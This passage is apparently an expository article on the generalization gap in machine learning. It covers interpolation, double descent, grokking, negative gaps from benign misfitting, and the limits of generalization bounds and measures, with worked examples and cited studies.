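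In real networks, too, the gap can shrink as performance gets worse. In the large-batch experiments of Oyedotun and colleagues, LeNet-5, a small image network, learned to classify pictures of clothing. With batches of 128, its training error was 0% and its test error was 7.74%. With batches of 8,192, its training error was 5.81% and its test error was 10.45%. The larger batches reduced the gap from 7.74 to 4.64 percentage points but raised both errors.

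Measuring a model's gap requires its test error, so anyone who has measured the gaps of two models can compare their test errors directly. Ranking models by gap would be more useful if one could estimate the gap without test data, as generalization measures such as sharpness aim to do.

### When every candidate fits its training data

The smallest gap does mark the best model when all the candidates have the same training error. Large networks often meet this condition because they interpolate, meaning that they fit every training label. If every candidate has zero training error, each one's gap equals its test error, so ranking by gap is correct but gives the same order as ranking by test error.

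*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) compares five such learners on an artificial task. Each input has one informative feature and 16 random bits, and on average 15% of the labels are flipped, so no classifier can have a test error below 15%. All five learners had a training error of about 0.1% on 4,096 examples, but their test errors ranged from about 15.1% to 28.1%. A decision tree grown to full depth had the highest test error, and a learner that Nikolaou designed had the lowest. That learner looks up the stored label for any training input and otherwise takes a majority vote among training examples with the same informative feature.

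That best learner's test error is within 0.1 points of the lowest possible, yet it has a gap of 15 points, which many practitioners would read as serious overfitting. Any other model that fits these noisy labels must also have a gap of about 15 points or more.

### Nine classifiers on political statements

Hasan, Roy and Nafis (2025) found in *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection* that weak models can have tiny gaps in practice. They used LIAR, a collection of about 12,800 short political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated on a six-step scale of truthfulness. They trained nine standard classifiers, none of them a neural network, to predict the rating from the words of the statement alone. The table gives results for six of the nine in percent, with gaps computed from unrounded accuracies.

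| Classifier | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra Trees | 99.8 | 25.7 | 74.2 |
| Support vector machine | 80.5 | 25.3 | 55.2 |
| Decision tree | 63.6 | 25.1 | 38.5 |
| Naive Bayes | 23.9 | 21.9 | 1.9 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 23.5 | 22.0 | 1.5 |
| AdaBoost | 23.6 | 23.0 | 0.6 |

The three classifiers with gaps under two points have the three lowest test accuracies of the nine. Ranking by gap would put AdaBoost first and Extra Trees, which shares the highest test accuracy, second to last. The test accuracies differ by less than four points, and with 1,283 test statements each has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the order among the better classifiers means little. But the gap varies by almost 75 points across the same models, nearly all of it because of differences in training accuracy, which is another reason to distrust it here.

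Hasan and colleagues take the large gaps as evidence of "shortcut learning", in which a model relies on names and slogans instead of meaning. The gaps can't establish that, because a classifier that had memorized individual statements would produce the same numbers. A slogan that was associated with false ratings throughout LIAR would also have raised both training and test accuracy.

### Nearest neighbours with noisy labels

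In the earlier example with 10% label noise, the 1-nearest-neighbour rule had a training error of zero and a test error of 18%, while the ideal predictor had an error of 10% on both sets, and so no gap. With noise rate $p$, the rule's test error in large samples is $2p(1-p)$, which is close to twice the lowest possible error for small $p$.

The same classifier's gap depends on whether the test labels are noisy or clean. The nearest-neighbour rule errs 18% of the time against noisy labels. Against clean labels it errs only when the neighbour it copies has a flipped label, which happens 10% of the time, while the ideal predictor makes no errors. Since the rule's training error is zero, its gap is 18 points on the noisy test set and 10 on the clean one.

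If three neighbours vote, a new point gets the wrong class when at least two of their labels are flipped, which happens with probability $3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028$. The error on noisy test labels is then $0.1 \times 0.972 + 0.9 \times 0.028$, or 12.2%. Each training point is one of its own three neighbours, so the vote goes against its label only if both other labels differ from it, which has probability $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.09$. Using three neighbours therefore raises training error from 0 to 9%, lowers test error from 18% to 12.2%, and shrinks the gap from 18 points to 3.2.

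In this family, the better model also has the smaller gap, but most of the narrowing, 9 of 14.8 points, comes from worse performance on the training set.

### Benign and tempered overfitting

The nearest-neighbour rule interpolates noisy labels, which raises its risk moderately. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by how large this increase is as the training set grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the risk approaches the lowest possible value, catastrophic if it approaches that of random guessing, and tempered if it settles in between. With two classes and 10% label noise, the risk approaches 10% if overfitting is benign, 50% if it is catastrophic, and a value in between if it is tempered.

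Methods that interpolate have zero training error, so their test error equals the gap. Even a benign method keeps a gap of 10 points however much data it trains on, because it fits the randomly flipped labels in the training set but cannot predict which test labels are flipped. A model can therefore be as good as possible even if its gap does not shrink with more data.

Deep networks trained to zero training error mostly fall into the tempered class. Mallinar and colleagues trained a network to distinguish animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. Its test error rose with the share of flipped labels and stayed above the optimum as the training set grew. When they trained the same architecture on handwritten digits, its error on clean labels approached the optimum as the training set grew if training stopped after one pass through the data, but not if it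 continued to interpolation. Stopping early here both improves the model and narrows the gap, because most flipped labels are left unfitted and the training error stays near the noise rate.

Whether overfitting is benign, tempered or catastrophic depends on details that training error does not show. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) analyses a rule that predicts a weighted average of the training labels, with a parameter $\beta$ that controls how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. In $d$ dimensions, its overfitting is catastrophic for $\beta < d$, benign at $\beta = d$, and tempered for $\beta > d$. Dimension also matters for networks. According to the survey of results in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), one type of two-layer network overfits benignly when the number of dimensions far exceeds the square of the number of examples,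 but its overfitting is tempered in one dimension.

Every interpolator stores the same amount of label noise, but interpolators differ in how much of it affects their predictions on new inputs. Nikolaou measures this by training two copies of a model on independent samples and counting how often they disagree. In the artificial task, two nearest-neighbour classifiers disagreed on 30% of new inputs and had a test error of 27%. Two random forests, which average many decision trees, disagreed on 1.4% and had a test error of 15.4%. Almost all of the forest's gap came from noise in the test labels.

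### Double descent

As a model grows, its test error often falls, rises to a peak, then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The peak occurs near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the model can fit every training label.

In linear regression, the expected training and test errors can be computed exactly. Suppose 100 training points have labels that are pure noise with variance 1, and we fit them by least squares with $p$ independent Gaussian features. When $p < 99$, the expected training error is $1 - p/100$ and the expected test error is $1 + p/(99-p)$. When $p > 101$, infinitely many fits have zero training error. Gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest weight norm, and its expected test error is $1 + 100/(p-101)$.

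| Parameters | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2.02 | 1.52 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 11.00 | 10.90 |
| 110 | 0 | 12.11 | 12.11 |
| 200 | 0 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The gap widens up to the threshold because training error falls while test error rises. Near 100 parameters, there is essentially only one way to fit all the labels, and it usually requires very large weights, which make predictions on new points erratic. With more parameters, the model can fit the same noise using many small weights, and its predictions become less erratic. Training error no longer changes, so the gap and the test error fall together. Because these labels are pure noise, the best possible test error is 1 and the table shows no first descent. Labels with a real signal would produce one.

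Ranking models by gap also fails for the first and last rows. The model with 20 parameters has less than half the gap of the model with 1,000, but its test error is higher.

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, reproduced the pattern in image networks of increasing width, trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels randomized. They measured cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the correct label. Training cross-entropy reached almost zero at the threshold and stayed there, while test cross-entropy peaked near the threshold and then declined. The peak largely disappeared when they averaged the predicted probabilities of eight networks trained with a noisier form of gradient descent.

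When labels are completely random, a network does best by giving each of the ten classes probability 1/10, for a loss of 2.303. At one width near the peak, single networks had an average loss of 8.659, and the ensemble had a loss of 2.303. This supports the view that much of the peak comes from confident predictions based on just one of many possible fits, although the two sets of networks were also trained differently.

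Double descent also occurs outside deep learning, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back to about three decades before it was popularized in 2018 and 2019. According to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), theorists can derive the peak rigorously in linear and kernel models, but the theory is less complete for deep networks. Practitioners may never see double descent, since *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it is not expected when they stop training early.

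### Grokking

Test error can also fall late in a single training run. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on half of the table for division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect close to one million.

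Training and test accuracy both start near 1%, as expected from random guessing among 97 answers, so there is almost no gap. By 1,000 steps the gap is close to 99 points, and it stays very large for about 100,000 steps before shrinking to almost nothing. Training error is near zero after the first thousandth of the run, so it cannot show when the network starts to generalize.

The gap at 10,000 steps correctly measures the network at that moment, but it doesn't show where the run will end. Longer training doesn't always close the gap, either. On the operation $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the networks memorized their training examples but never generalized within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table to learn from. Early in training, no one could have told this run from the successful one by looking only at the training and test errors.

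Later research has made the delay look less mysterious. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced the delay on images and language and removed it on arithmetic. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that it occurs in linear regression with weight decay: the model overfits early, generalizes poorly for a long time, and eventually reaches an arbitrarily small error. The length of the delay depends on the training settings, and the right ones eliminate it. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) separates three events that people tend to group together as grokking: fitting the training data, learning a useful feature, and reaching high test accuracy. In its model, the useful feature can be almost fully learned while leftover irrelevant features still keep test accuracy low.

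### When loss and accuracy disagree

People usually train classifiers on cross-entropy and judge them by accuracy, so every model has at least two gaps. These gaps can move in opposite directions because cross-entropy depends on the model's confidence, while accuracy doesn't.

A two-class model that gets 88% of test items right and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.9 has a test loss of $0.88 \times 0.105 + 0.12 \times 2.303$, or about 0.37. If more training raises its accuracy to 91% and the probability it gives its answers to 0.999, its loss rises by two thirds, to about 0.62, even though it makes fewer mistakes. Almost all of that loss comes from the 9% of items on which it is confidently wrong.

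Ordinary training can widen the loss gap while validation error falls. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can still lower its training loss by scaling up its outputs, which makes it more confident everywhere. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that a linear classifier's weights keep growing logarithmically with training time. Its loss on a held-out set then grows too, provided that the classifier it converges to gets at least one item in that set wrong. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, validation loss rose from 0.52 at epoch 50 to 1.18 at epoch 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The loss gap nearly tripled, from 0.42 to 1.18. The error gap rose only from 8.4 to 8.9 points, because training error fell slightly more than validation error did.

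Language models show a similar split. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes a conventional model with a billion weights, trained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its validation loss eventually rose, but its results on multiple-choice tests continued to improve. The model assigned lower probabilities to the correct answers than before, but its probabilities for the incorrect answers fell further, and its choice depends only on the difference between them.

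A rising validation loss can be harmful, however. In *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026), validation loss was lowest around epochs 4 to 6 and then rose, while accuracy fell from 74.77% at epoch 6 to 73.60% at epoch 9. Temperature scaling helps separate a harmless rise from a harmful one. It corrects for general overconfidence by dividing the network's outputs by a constant chosen on held-out data, which leaves every predicted class unchanged. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) recommends tracking the loss after temperature scaling when choosing among versions of a model. The uncorrected loss still matters to users who need reliable probabilities.

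### Using the gap to decide what to change

The best argument for using the gap is that it helps people decide what to change, even if it doesn't help them decide which model to pick. Practitioners use it this way to diagnose underfitting and overfitting, with mixed results.

LeNet-5 trained with batches of 8,192 had a training error of 5.81%, which suggests that it had not finished learning its training data. When Oyedotun and colleagues switched to batches of 128 partway through training, training error fell to 0% and test error fell from 10.45% to 7.50%. The training error had correctly indicated the problem. But the gap widened from 4.64 to 7.50 percentage points, so anyone trying to keep it small would have rejected the change that improved the model.

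Adding data is a less reliable remedy. In the regression on pure noise, a model with 110 parameters and 50 training points has zero training error and an expected test error of 1.85. Doubling the data to 100 points brings the model to the interpolation threshold and raises its test error to 12.11. With 1,000 points the error is 1.12, so adding data eventually lowers test error but can first raise it sharply. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this effect for a model of fixed size. Regularization is safer here, since a small penalty on large weights removed the peak in Nikolaou's experiments. For the nearest-neighbour rule, extra data has no effect on the 18-point gap, but letting more neighbours vote reduces it.

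The same advice can mislead in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on chosen examples. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained the model Olmo3-7B on worked solutions to problems and compared runs with the same number of updates. With 51,200 updates, one pass through 51,200 solutions gave an average accuracy of 17% on three mathematics and science benchmarks. Thirty-two passes through 1,600 solutions gave 39%, even though repetition drove training loss towards zero and raised the loss on held-out solutions. The usual remedy for that pattern is more examples and fewer repetitions, but here the run with more examples and fewer repetitions was less accurate.

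Part of the improvement came from models finishing more of their answers before running out of space. They finished only 24% after one epoch of training, against 89% after 32. Repetition also has limits. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, peaked at 29% after 8 epochs and fell to 12% after 128. More data did help when training also ran longer and the solutions came from a capable model. Olmo3-7B averaged 26.1% after 16 epochs on 400 mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-8B, and 35.5% after 16 epochs on 1,600. With solutions from a much smaller model, the same increase in data raised the average only from 20.6% to 20.8%.

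Hasan and colleagues added artificial examples of the rarer ratings to LIAR but saw no meaningful gain. They did this to correct the imbalance between ratings, so the result is only weak evidence about whether more real statements would help. They concluded that the text of a statement contains too little information about its truth. If so, no other classifier would raise test accuracy much, although replacing Extra Trees with AdaBoost would remove nearly all of the gap.

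A model can also have a large gap and almost nothing to fix. Nikolaou's random forest had a gap of about 15 points, but even a perfect fix would have lowered its test error by only about half a point.

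## When training error is higher than test error

Some models do better on new data than on the data they trained on, so their gap is negative. Chance can produce this when the test set is small: for a model with 10% error, a gap of −2 points on 500 test items means little. A negative gap that persists over many random splits needs another explanation, because a method that really minimizes training error cannot have one on average. As before, let $\hat h$ be the classifier in a class with the lowest training error and $h^*$ the one with the lowest risk. Then

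$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R_S(\hat h)] \le \mathbb{E}[\hat R_S(h^*)] = R_P(h^*) \le \mathbb{E}[R_P(\hat h)].$$

The equality holds because $h^*$ does not depend on the sample. So if the gap stays negative, either the reported training error is not that of the finished model, the training and test samples come from different distributions, or training did not minimize the training error.

### How software reports training loss

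Many negative gaps arise because software measures the two losses under different conditions. Dropout, a form of regularization, switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at each training step. According to the Keras documentation, quoted in a reply to mgilson (2017), *evaluating on training data gives different loss*, the software library turns off both dropout and penalties on large weights at test time. The reported training loss is therefore measured with parts of the network switched off, and it may include a penalty that the test loss leaves out. Data augmentation also raises the training loss, since randomly cropped or distorted photographs are harder to classify than clean ones. In the PyTorch forum thread *Validation Loss Lower than the Training Loss*, one experienced user names regularization such as dropout and data augmentation as the most common causes.

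Training loss can also be higher because of when it is measured. Software usually averages it over a whole epoch, while the network is still improving, but measures the held-out loss at the end. The training loss is therefore half an epoch out of date on average, and *Training Loss > Validation Loss?* recommends shifting the training curve half an epoch to the left before comparing the two. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) defines its "generalization gap" as final test accuracy minus average accuracy during training, so a model can score well on it just by improving as it trains. One method it tested still had a test accuracy 51.24 points below its average training accuracy on one series of tasks, which averaging can't explain, because including earlier results tends to lower the training accuracy.

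A researcher can check for all of these causes by running the finished network over its training set with dropout, augmentation and penalties off, then comparing that loss with the test loss. A user of the fast.ai library did this in *Train_loss at training is much more than the actual train_loss*. The reported training loss was 0.137 and the validation loss was 0.178. Rescoring the finished model gave a training loss of 0.0155 and the same validation loss, so the real gap was about 0.16 rather than 0.04.

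Using the same data for both measurements is another good test. In *Different training and validation loss for same data*, a user supplied identical images as training and validation sets, and the validation loss was still consistently lower, so a difference in the data could not have been the cause. Checking the arithmetic can also help. A reply to Ays in *Validation loss is way Lower than the training loss* suggests that the code may sum the losses in each batch instead of averaging them. Training batches of 64 and validation batches of 16 would then make the training loss look four times as large at equal performance.

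### Noisier training labels and easier test sets

If the gap is still negative after rescoring, the cause may be a difference between the training and test data. For example, if 10% of the training labels are wrong and experts have corrected all the test labels, a classifier that always gives the true answer has a training error of 10% and a test error of zero, for a gap of −10 points. Having the same people relabel a random sample from each set can show whether the rates of label error differ.

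The test items may also be easier. Gowdham (2017), in *Training accuracy is lesser than validation accuracy*, shuffled the two sets and trained again. Validation accuracy was still higher at first, which epoch averaging could explain, but training accuracy overtook it after a few epochs. Easier test data can also affect variational autoencoders, which learn to give high probability to data such as images. Their gap can turn negative if the test data have lower entropy (roughly, less variety) than the training data, according to a model answer in *RPC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about research papers.

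Sometimes people make the training data harder on purpose. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) mentions data pruning, which can remove easy examples, and robust objectives, which give more weight to groups on which the model does badly. Scoring the model on an equally weighted random sample of the original data shows how much of the gap comes from these changes.

### One training example and 1,000 nuisance dimensions

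Ranade and Sahai's main result is a negative gap with none of these causes. They study linear regression, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. One coordinate, the signal, determines the label exactly, and the other $d$ are nuisance coordinates unrelated to the label. A fresh input is $(\sqrt{\gamma}\,y, z)$, where the label $y$ and the $d$ entries of $z$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the signal has $\gamma$ times the variance of each nuisance coordinate. The only training example is $(\sqrt{\gamma}, v)$ with label 1, where $v$ is a fixed nuisance vector whose squared length is $d$, which is typical for $z$.

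Training starts with all weights at zero. The model then predicts 0 everywhere, and its squared error is 1 on the training example and 1 on average on fresh inputs. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ sets the weights to $\eta$ times the training example. The prediction on that example becomes $\eta(\gamma + d)$, so

$$E_{\text{train}} = (\eta(\gamma + d) - 1)^2.$$

On a fresh input the prediction is $\eta(\gamma y + v \cdot z)$. The product $v \cdot z$ has mean zero and variance $d$ and is independent of $y$, so

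$$E_{\text{test}} = (\eta\gamma - 1)^2 + d\eta^2.$$

The first term is the error from giving the signal the wrong weight, and the second is the noise that the nuisance coordinates add. Setting the derivative to zero gives the learning rate with the lowest test error, $\eta = \gamma/(\gamma^2 + d)$. The table uses $\gamma = 100$ and $d = 1{,}000$.

| Learning rate | Prediction on the training example | Training error | Test error |
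|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no step) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/1,100 (interpolating) | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 2/1,100 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1/110 (lowest test error) | 10 | 81 | 0.09 |

The step that fits the training example exactly learns almost nothing useful. The signal contributes 1/11 of the prediction of 1, and the nuisance coordinates contribute the other 10/11, which doesn't help on a fresh input. Giving the signal nearly its full weight requires a step ten times as long, and the model then predicts 10 on the training example, where the label is 1. Any step that does no worse on the training example than predicting zero has a test error of at least 0.67.

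The large training error comes from multiplying the nuisance vector by itself. On the training example, the nuisance part of the prediction is $\eta\, v \cdot v = \eta d$, or 9.09 at the best learning rate. On a fresh input, it is $\eta\, v \cdot z$, a sum of 1,000 terms of random sign that mostly cancel, so its typical size is 0.29. The squared contribution is 1,000 times as large on the training example as on a fresh input.

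Ranade and Sahai give a physical version. Suppose 1,000 sensors respond to a quantity with unknown sensitivities, and each adds noise with variance 10. Someone records all the sensors once while the quantity is known to be 1. To estimate a new value, they multiply each sensor's new reading by its recorded reading and average the products. On new readings, the two noises are independent, so their products average close to zero, and the expected squared error is about 0.12. On the original recording, the rule multiplies each noise by itself. Those squares average about 10, so the estimate is about 11 instead of 1.

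### The range of sample sizes

With $n$ training examples, the best approach is to average them, which reduces the nuisance noise. In the extended model, every example has the same signal and the label 1, and the nuisance vectors are at right angles to each other. If the averaged predictor gives the signal its correct weight, its errors are

$$E_{\text{test}} = \frac{d}{\gamma^2 n}, \qquad E_{\text{train}} = \left(\frac{d}{\gamma n}\right)^2.$$

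Test error is small once $n$ is well above $d/\gamma^2$, but training error remains large until $n$ approaches $d/\gamma$. Between these two sample sizes, any linear combination of the training examples that predicts well on new data will fit the training data worse than predicting zero does. Ranade and Sahai call this benign misfitting, by analogy with benign overfitting.

For $\gamma = 100$ and $d = 50{,}000$, the two sizes are 5 and 500. With 100 examples, the interpolating predictor has a test error of 0.70. The best predictor multiplies its weights by about 5.7, which lowers the test error to 0.048 but raises the training error from 0 to 22. Interpolation needs 500 examples to reach a test error of 0.25, while the best predictor needs about 15. With 5,000 examples, the best predictor has a training error of about 0.01 and a test error of 0.001, so the gap is still negative but both errors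 are small.

The usual diagnosis, severe underfitting, would be wrong in this window. The standard advice for a training error of 22 would be to fit the training data better, but that leads towards the interpolating predictor, which has a test error of 0.70. A penalty on large weights would not help either, because the weights need to be larger.

### Why one pass of gradient descent works

Stochastic gradient descent can reach this region by using each example once. Before the model trains on an example, the only nuisance vectors in its weights are those of earlier examples, which are at right angles to the new one. The prediction on the new example and the error that determines the size of the update therefore depend only on the signal. Each update multiplies the remaining signal error by $1 - \eta\gamma$. It also adds the example's nuisance vector to the weights, which makes the prediction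 on that example overshoot, and no later update in the pass corrects this.

Ranade and Sahai trace a run with 100 examples and a learning rate of 0.0002, again with $\gamma = 100$ and $d = 50{,}000$. Each update reduces the signal error by 2% and multiplies the error on the example just used by about −9. By their formulas, one pass gives a test error of 0.067, close to the minimum of 0.048, and a training error of 23.7. A learning rate of 0.00001, which is safe for repeated passes, gives a training error of 0.18 but a test error of 0.82. The larger rate is useful only for the first pass, because later passes multiply errors that are already large by about −9, and both training and test performance get worse.

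Ordinary monitoring would miss the misfit, because the training loss that software records as each example arrives falls from 1 to about 0.02 during the pass, and the held-out loss falls too. The error of 23.7 appears only when the finished model is rescored on its training set. The recorded loss is therefore far too low, whereas with dropout it was too high. An attacker could also use the misfit to identify who was in the training set, by looking for unusually large errors instead of unusually small ones. Language models do much of their training in a single pass too, but a result about linear regression does not show that they misfit their training text.

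### How far the result extends

The training and test data in this model come from different distributions. All the training labels are 1, while the test labels vary around 0, and the training nuisance vectors are exactly equal in length and exactly perpendicular to each other. A model that always output 1 would fit the training set perfectly but be useless on the test set. The negative gap here is therefore a total gap rather than a within-distribution one. Ranade and Sahai report that the same effects, including the two separate sample sizes, the forced misfit and the success of one-pass training, persist when both samples come from one Gaussian distribution. They leave the proof to a companion paper listed as in preparation.

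An earlier result shows that the gap can be negative even when training and test data come from the same distribution. In *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Koren, Livni and colleagues (2022) construct convex problems in which one pass of SGD brings the risk close to its minimum as the sample grows, while the training error stays above a fixed constant. Their loss penalizes weights on certain coordinates, which differ from example to example. Each update moves the weights onto a coordinate that earlier examples penalize but later ones almost certainly do not, which raises the training error but hardly affects the error on fresh data. By the replace-one identity, training on an example in such a problem leads to a higher loss on that example, on average, than training on another in its place.

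The construction is extreme because its number of dimensions grows exponentially with the number of examples. It also depends on the path training takes. When Koren and colleagues let the algorithm draw examples at random with replacement, they proved that the gap shrinks towards zero. In Ranade and Sahai's model, every good linear combination of the training examples has the misfit, so it does not depend on the algorithm.

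In other linear problems, by contrast, the best predictor must have a training error far below the noise variance. Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, study linear regression with random inputs and more features than examples, where the two numbers grow in proportion. When the label noise has a small variance $\sigma^2$, any method with a training error above a constant times $\sigma^4$, which is much smaller than $\sigma^2$, predicts worse than the best method. Neither result gives a general rule about how closely to fit training data.

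Knowing which direction carries the signal would also remove the conflict, since a predictor that uses only that coordinate makes no errors on either set. Ranade and Sahai prove that without this knowledge, adding weights in directions that the training examples do not cover does not help a linear predictor. Every possible signal direction has a mirror image that would have produced the same training data, and a guess that lowers the test error for one raises it by more for the other.

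Nonlinear predictors can avoid this problem. Ranade and Sahai split the training data into three parts, build a linear predictor with the correct signal weight from each, and predict the median of the three outputs. On any training example, the two predictors that did not use it both give exactly 1, so the median is 1 however far the third overshoots. Training error is zero, and test error is at most $6d/(\gamma^2 n)$, which also becomes small once $n$ is well above $d/\gamma^2$. A small neural network could represent this rule, but Ranade and Sahai do not show that ordinary training would find it.

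## Predicting the gap from the trained network alone

Measuring a gap takes labelled examples not used in training, and these may be scarce or come from the wrong distribution. A chemist who wants predictions for a new family of compounds may have labels only for old ones. Researchers have therefore looked for generalization measures, which are numbers computed from a network, its training data and sometimes its training procedure. These numbers should be higher when the gap is larger. A good measure would let researchers train on all their labelled data. It might also help explain why one network has a smaller gap than another, which a test score does not.

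Most of the candidates belong to five families:

- Capacity measures, such as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension or the number of weights, depend only on the architecture.
- Norms measure how large the weights are, or how far training moved them from their starting values. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which it can stretch its input. The path norm combines the products of the weights along every route from input to output.
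- The margin on a training example is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. Large margins should accompany small gaps.
- Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. Keskar and colleagues linked it to the lower test accuracy of large-batch training.
- PAC-Bayes measures compare a probability distribution over weights that the researcher fixes before seeing the data, called the prior, with one centred on the trained network, called the posterior.

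### What a bound promises

Some of these measures come with a generalization bound, a theorem guaranteeing that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training sample, the risk is no higher than the training error plus a penalty. The risk may be far below that limit. Theorists call a bound vacuous if the limit is no lower than the error rate of random guessing, which is 90% for ten equally common classes.

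A common form of the PAC-Bayes bound shows where the looseness comes from. Let $\Pi$ be the prior, $Q$ the posterior and $f_w$ the network with weights $w$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[R_P(f_w)] \le \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[\hat R_S(f_w)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. With 50,000 training images and $\delta = 0.05$, a KL of 5,000 gives a penalty of about 22 percentage points, and a KL of 81,000 gives one of about 90 points. So the KL has to be well below the number of training images for the penalty to be small. If a code chosen in advance can describe the network in $b$ bits, the KL is at most $b \ln 2$. Storing each of the Inception network's 1.6 million weights in 32 bits gives a penalty of about 1,900 points. Reducing that to 22 points would require compressing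 the network to about 900 bytes.

Bounds can also rise while test error falls. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. As the training set size $n$ grew, test error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.43}$, while two published norm-based bounds rose at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. At those rates, ten times as much data divides the test error by 2.7 and multiplies the bounds by at least 4.8. The bounds rose because the norms in them grew with the training set. The problem was less severe when training used larger batches.

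### Two impossibility results

Uniform convergence gives one guarantee for a whole class of classifiers, and that class may include many that training would never produce. Nagarajan and Kolter use a linear classifier to prove that uniform convergence can fail even when the class is limited to the classifiers that the algorithm does produce on the data in question.

In their example, each input has a signal that determines the label and $D$ noise coordinates with variance $32/D$ each. One step of training adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. On a fresh input, the signal then contributes 4 towards the correct answer. The noise contributes a random amount, typically of size $32\sqrt{n/D}$, or about 1 if $D = 1{,}000n$, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training input, the noise vector is multiplied by itself, as in Ranade and Sahai's model, which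 adds about 32 more towards the correct answer.

If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input and keep the labels, the signal still contributes 4, but the noise contributes about −32, so the classifier gets every input wrong. The reversed sample was exactly as likely as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound has to hold, on nearly all samples, for every classifier the algorithm could have produced from any of them. It therefore has to cover this classifier, which has a risk near zero but an error of 100% on the reversed sample. The bound is close to 1, although the true gap is close to 0.

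Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a two-layer network that learned to distinguish points on two nested spheres in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these points, even though its test error was low. Their argument does not cover other tools, such as stability, or networks trained with explicit regularization.

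A second objection applies to any formula, whatever the proof behind it. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) show that no number computed only from a network and its training set can be close to the risk for every algorithm and every distribution. Suppose there are $2n$ images with two possible labels, and a network fits a training sample of $n$ of them. Its risk is zero if it also labels the other images correctly, but about a quarter if their true labels are unrelated to its answers. The network and the training set are identical in both cases, so any formula gives the same number for both and must be wrong by at least about an eighth in one of them. The full theorem shows that any such formula that works in the first case fails for about half of the combinations of algorithm and labelling in the second.

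A formula that also takes the training algorithm into account can do better, but Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns some tasks well from few examples, no bound can be tight for it on every distribution. In one of their cases, with 11 classes, no estimate comes within 0.45 of the risk more than 60% of the time, while a coin flip would do so 50% of the time. That case uses functions from modular arithmetic, and the theorem does not show that bounds must be loose on photographs with sensible labels. Gastpar and colleagues conclude that anyone who proposes a bound should name the distributions or algorithms for which it is meant to be tight, though they accept that others may not care about tightness everywhere. A held-out test set avoids the problem because it supplies labels that the training set lacks.

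### What makes the tight bounds tight

Defenders of bounds can reply that a bound only has to be informative for the networks people train, and that some bounds already are. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks by searching for the posterior that made the bound smallest. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues obtained the tightest bounds up to that time by compressing networks before bounding them, and argued that bounds this tight could explain generalization.

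Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined the terms of the compression bounds separately on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The training error in such a bound is that of the compressed network, and it was large, although modern networks usually fit their training data almost perfectly. As the training set grew, this error rose towards the compressed network's test error, while the KL barely changed. With a constant KL, the penalty in a bound of the form above still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but it would do so whatever the data were like. The bound on the error is valid, but most of it comes from the error that compression adds, which does little to explain why the original network generalizes.

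Zhang and Louis prefer a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels. For ResNet-50, a standard image network, this bound was close to the test error. It also ranked two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty. However, they compute it with a Gaussian process, a model of what the network would do if it were infinitely wide, so the bound is the same for every optimizer and learning rate and cannot be used to choose between two ways of training the same architecture.

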